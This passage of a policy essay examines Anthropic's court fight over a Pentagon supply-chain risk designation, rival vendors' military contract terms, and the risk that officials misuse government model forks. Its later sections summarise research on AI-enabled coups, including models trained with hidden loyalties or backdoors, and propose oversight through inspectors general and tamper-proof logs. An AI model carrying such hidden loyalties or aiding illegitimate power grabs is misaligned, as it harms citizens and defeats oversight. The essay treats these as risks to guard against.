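On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had misread the law, excused Hegseth from giving notice, departed from the court's precedents on fair procedure and ignored evidence of retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence.

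On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a reading that could apply to ordinary software suppliers. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and no decision has been reported since.

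For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out, since either designation was enough to do so. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was still "definitely" a risk because its terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description does not match the court records. According to RedState's account of the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic permitted weapons development. Lin found that the company had refused only two uses.

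### Who should decide what is allowed?

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that lawmakers and elected leaders should decide what the military may do, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who plans around a model needs to know that it will work.

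Anthropic replies that it never sought to approve operations. Amodei said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A company that declines to sell something is not vetoing government policy if the government can buy it elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

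The Pentagon's argument is stronger when it has fewer suppliers. When Anthropic was almost the only supplier of frontier models on classified networks, its terms came close to setting policy. Now that eight companies have agreements, the Pentagon can get around one vendor's limits by using another's model. The argument would become stronger again if all the leading vendors adopted the same limits.

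Anthropic also argued that a vendor knows where its model fails. In January Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is a good reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons for now, since a mistake could kill the wrong people. But the Pentagon can test a model under military conditions a vendor cannot reproduce. A vendor's knowledge of its model therefore justifies a warning and a demand for testing more than it justifies a permanent ban.

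The same argument works less well for surveillance, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but the company's better argument was that existing law was not written for AI.

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies have nevertheless bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. Until recently, a shortage of analysts limited what they could do with it. A fork could combine the movements, purchases and online posts of millions of people, so a practice that was tolerable on a small scale could become mass surveillance without any change in the law. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, backed Anthropic early in the case in their *Unopposed Motion of the American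 Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

Congress should change the law, because a vendor's private rule binds only that vendor's customers and the vendor can drop it at any time. But Congress may take years, and a contract limit does the country little harm in the meantime if officials can use other models for work the law clearly allows. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the former officials supporting Anthropic also said companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

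An agency that cannot accept a vendor's limits can cancel the contract. According to an early analysis in Lawfare, the concerns about the reliability of Claude's vendor were real, but Hegseth's measures went beyond what the law allows. Cancellation would address most of those concerns without alarming other suppliers, although it might leave Claude in contractors' products.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

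The full contracts of Anthropic's competitors are not public, so a comparison has to rely on excerpts and press reports.

xAI appears to have accepted the fewest limits. Press reports in February 2026 said it had agreed to "all lawful use" of Grok on classified systems, and it has announced no exceptions.

Google's classified agreement reportedly allows use for any lawful government purpose. Under the wording described in April press reports, the system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of intent is much weaker than a ban, and officials could argue about what oversight is appropriate. Some 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. Thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports that Andreas Kirsch, who is campaigning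 for a union at Google DeepMind, thinks the wording lets the Pentagon do what it wants.

OpenAI also accepted use for all lawful purposes, but obtained more specific wording. The contract excerpts it published prohibit the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment in early March that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. It also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use the service without a further change to the contract. It is not publicly known whether those agencies have since obtained one.

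Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would prevent the forbidden uses through its own constraints on the model rather than protections written into the contract, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*. The published contract excerpts suggest OpenAI has some of both kinds of protection. The weapons clause depends on department policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. The surveillance clause is firmer, but the word "intentional" would excuse an officer who collected Americans' data while looking for something else.

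OpenAI's written surveillance limit is close to the one that Anthropic lost its contract over. The Pentagon may have cared less about the limit itself than about who interprets it or, as Lin concluded, about Anthropic's public criticism.

### When a government misuses its own fork

All these contracts assume that the customer is basically acting lawfully. A more serious danger is that a few officials could secretly use a fork against their own country's citizens or institutions.

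In the 1970s, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church found that the CIA and the NSA had spied on Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War. Those programmes needed many staff to open letters, read messages and keep files, and any of them could object or talk to a journalist. A fork could do much of this work without the risk that it would object or go to the press.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought extended this argument to the seizure of power. Coups have always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who have often stopped them by refusing. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might not need their cooperation. The report identified three main dangers: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to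 the most powerful models.

An agency head could order training that made a government fork obey the head's office before the law. A vendor's insider could add a hidden loyalty as a backdoor. Secrecy also restricts access to a fork by design. But the argument about these risks concerns future systems that could replace large numbers of officials, and today's forks mostly help analysts search and summarise. Illegal surveillance is the more immediate danger, though no public evidence shows that anyone has used a fork for it.

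Training might give some protection. Anthropic trains Claude's values using a constitution, published in January 2026, that tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The D.C. Circuit described this training as one of Claude's restrictions, but Anthropic has not explained how much of it applies to Claude Gov, which it could do without revealing any secrets.

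Forethought recommended that developers train AI systems to follow the law and check them for hidden loyalties. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such training riskier for a vendor acting alone, because the Pentagon could treat a trained refusal as manipulation. It would be safer for the government to specify the refusals itself. For example, Congress could require a fork to refuse to search for Americans by their political views, and let inspectors test whether it refuses. The fork would sometimes refuse lawful work by mistake, so the agency would need a way to override it, and a record of each override that the officer requesting it could not control.

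### What inspectors, Congress and courts can examine

Inspectors general are probably best placed to catch misuse. They investigate waste and abuse inside the agencies, and they can demand documents and question staff. An inspector could read a fork's logs, compare its standing instructions with the approved ones, check the list of reports used to train it and send test requests to the copy analysts use. This would require technical staff cleared for the relevant compartments, and such staff are scarce.

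Inspectors general have limited independence. The defence secretary and the CIA director can each stop an investigation by their own inspector general on national security grounds, but must tell Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the ones who had sued.

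Congress has more power but less information. Agencies must keep its intelligence committees informed of their activities, and the committees can demand records and cut funding. But their oversight depends on what agencies tell them, and a legally required notice may contain very little, as Hegseth's six letters about Anthropic show. A committee would learn more by requesting specific records, such as every change to a fork's refusals or every search that involved Americans.

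Courts can order an agency to stop, but normally only after someone sues. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance programme because the people suing could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Someone a fork had put on a secret list would face the same difficulty. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some programmes in secret. However, it mainly reviews the rules for collecting and searching data, and may never see how a model behaves.

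Anthropic could make so much evidence public because it was a company suing over its own exclusion, and the government publicly filed its whole administrative record. A citizen under surveillance would have neither advantage.

Complaining is easier in Britain, where the Investigatory Powers Tribunal can hear a complaint from someone who cannot prove that an agency spied on them. The tribunal can also examine secret evidence without showing it to the complainant. A separate commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how the agencies use their surveillance powers. These arrangements predate language models, but they could be extended to forks fairly easily if the commissioner had engineers who could test the forks.

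All these bodies depend on logs controlled by the agency that may be misusing the fork. An agency could send a copy of each fork's log to its inspector general as the fork runs, and store it on a separate system where nobody at the agency can alter or delete it. Spies would want access to that system, so it would need protection as strong as the fork's. The risk is worth taking because an official could otherwise hide misuse of a fork by erasing the record.
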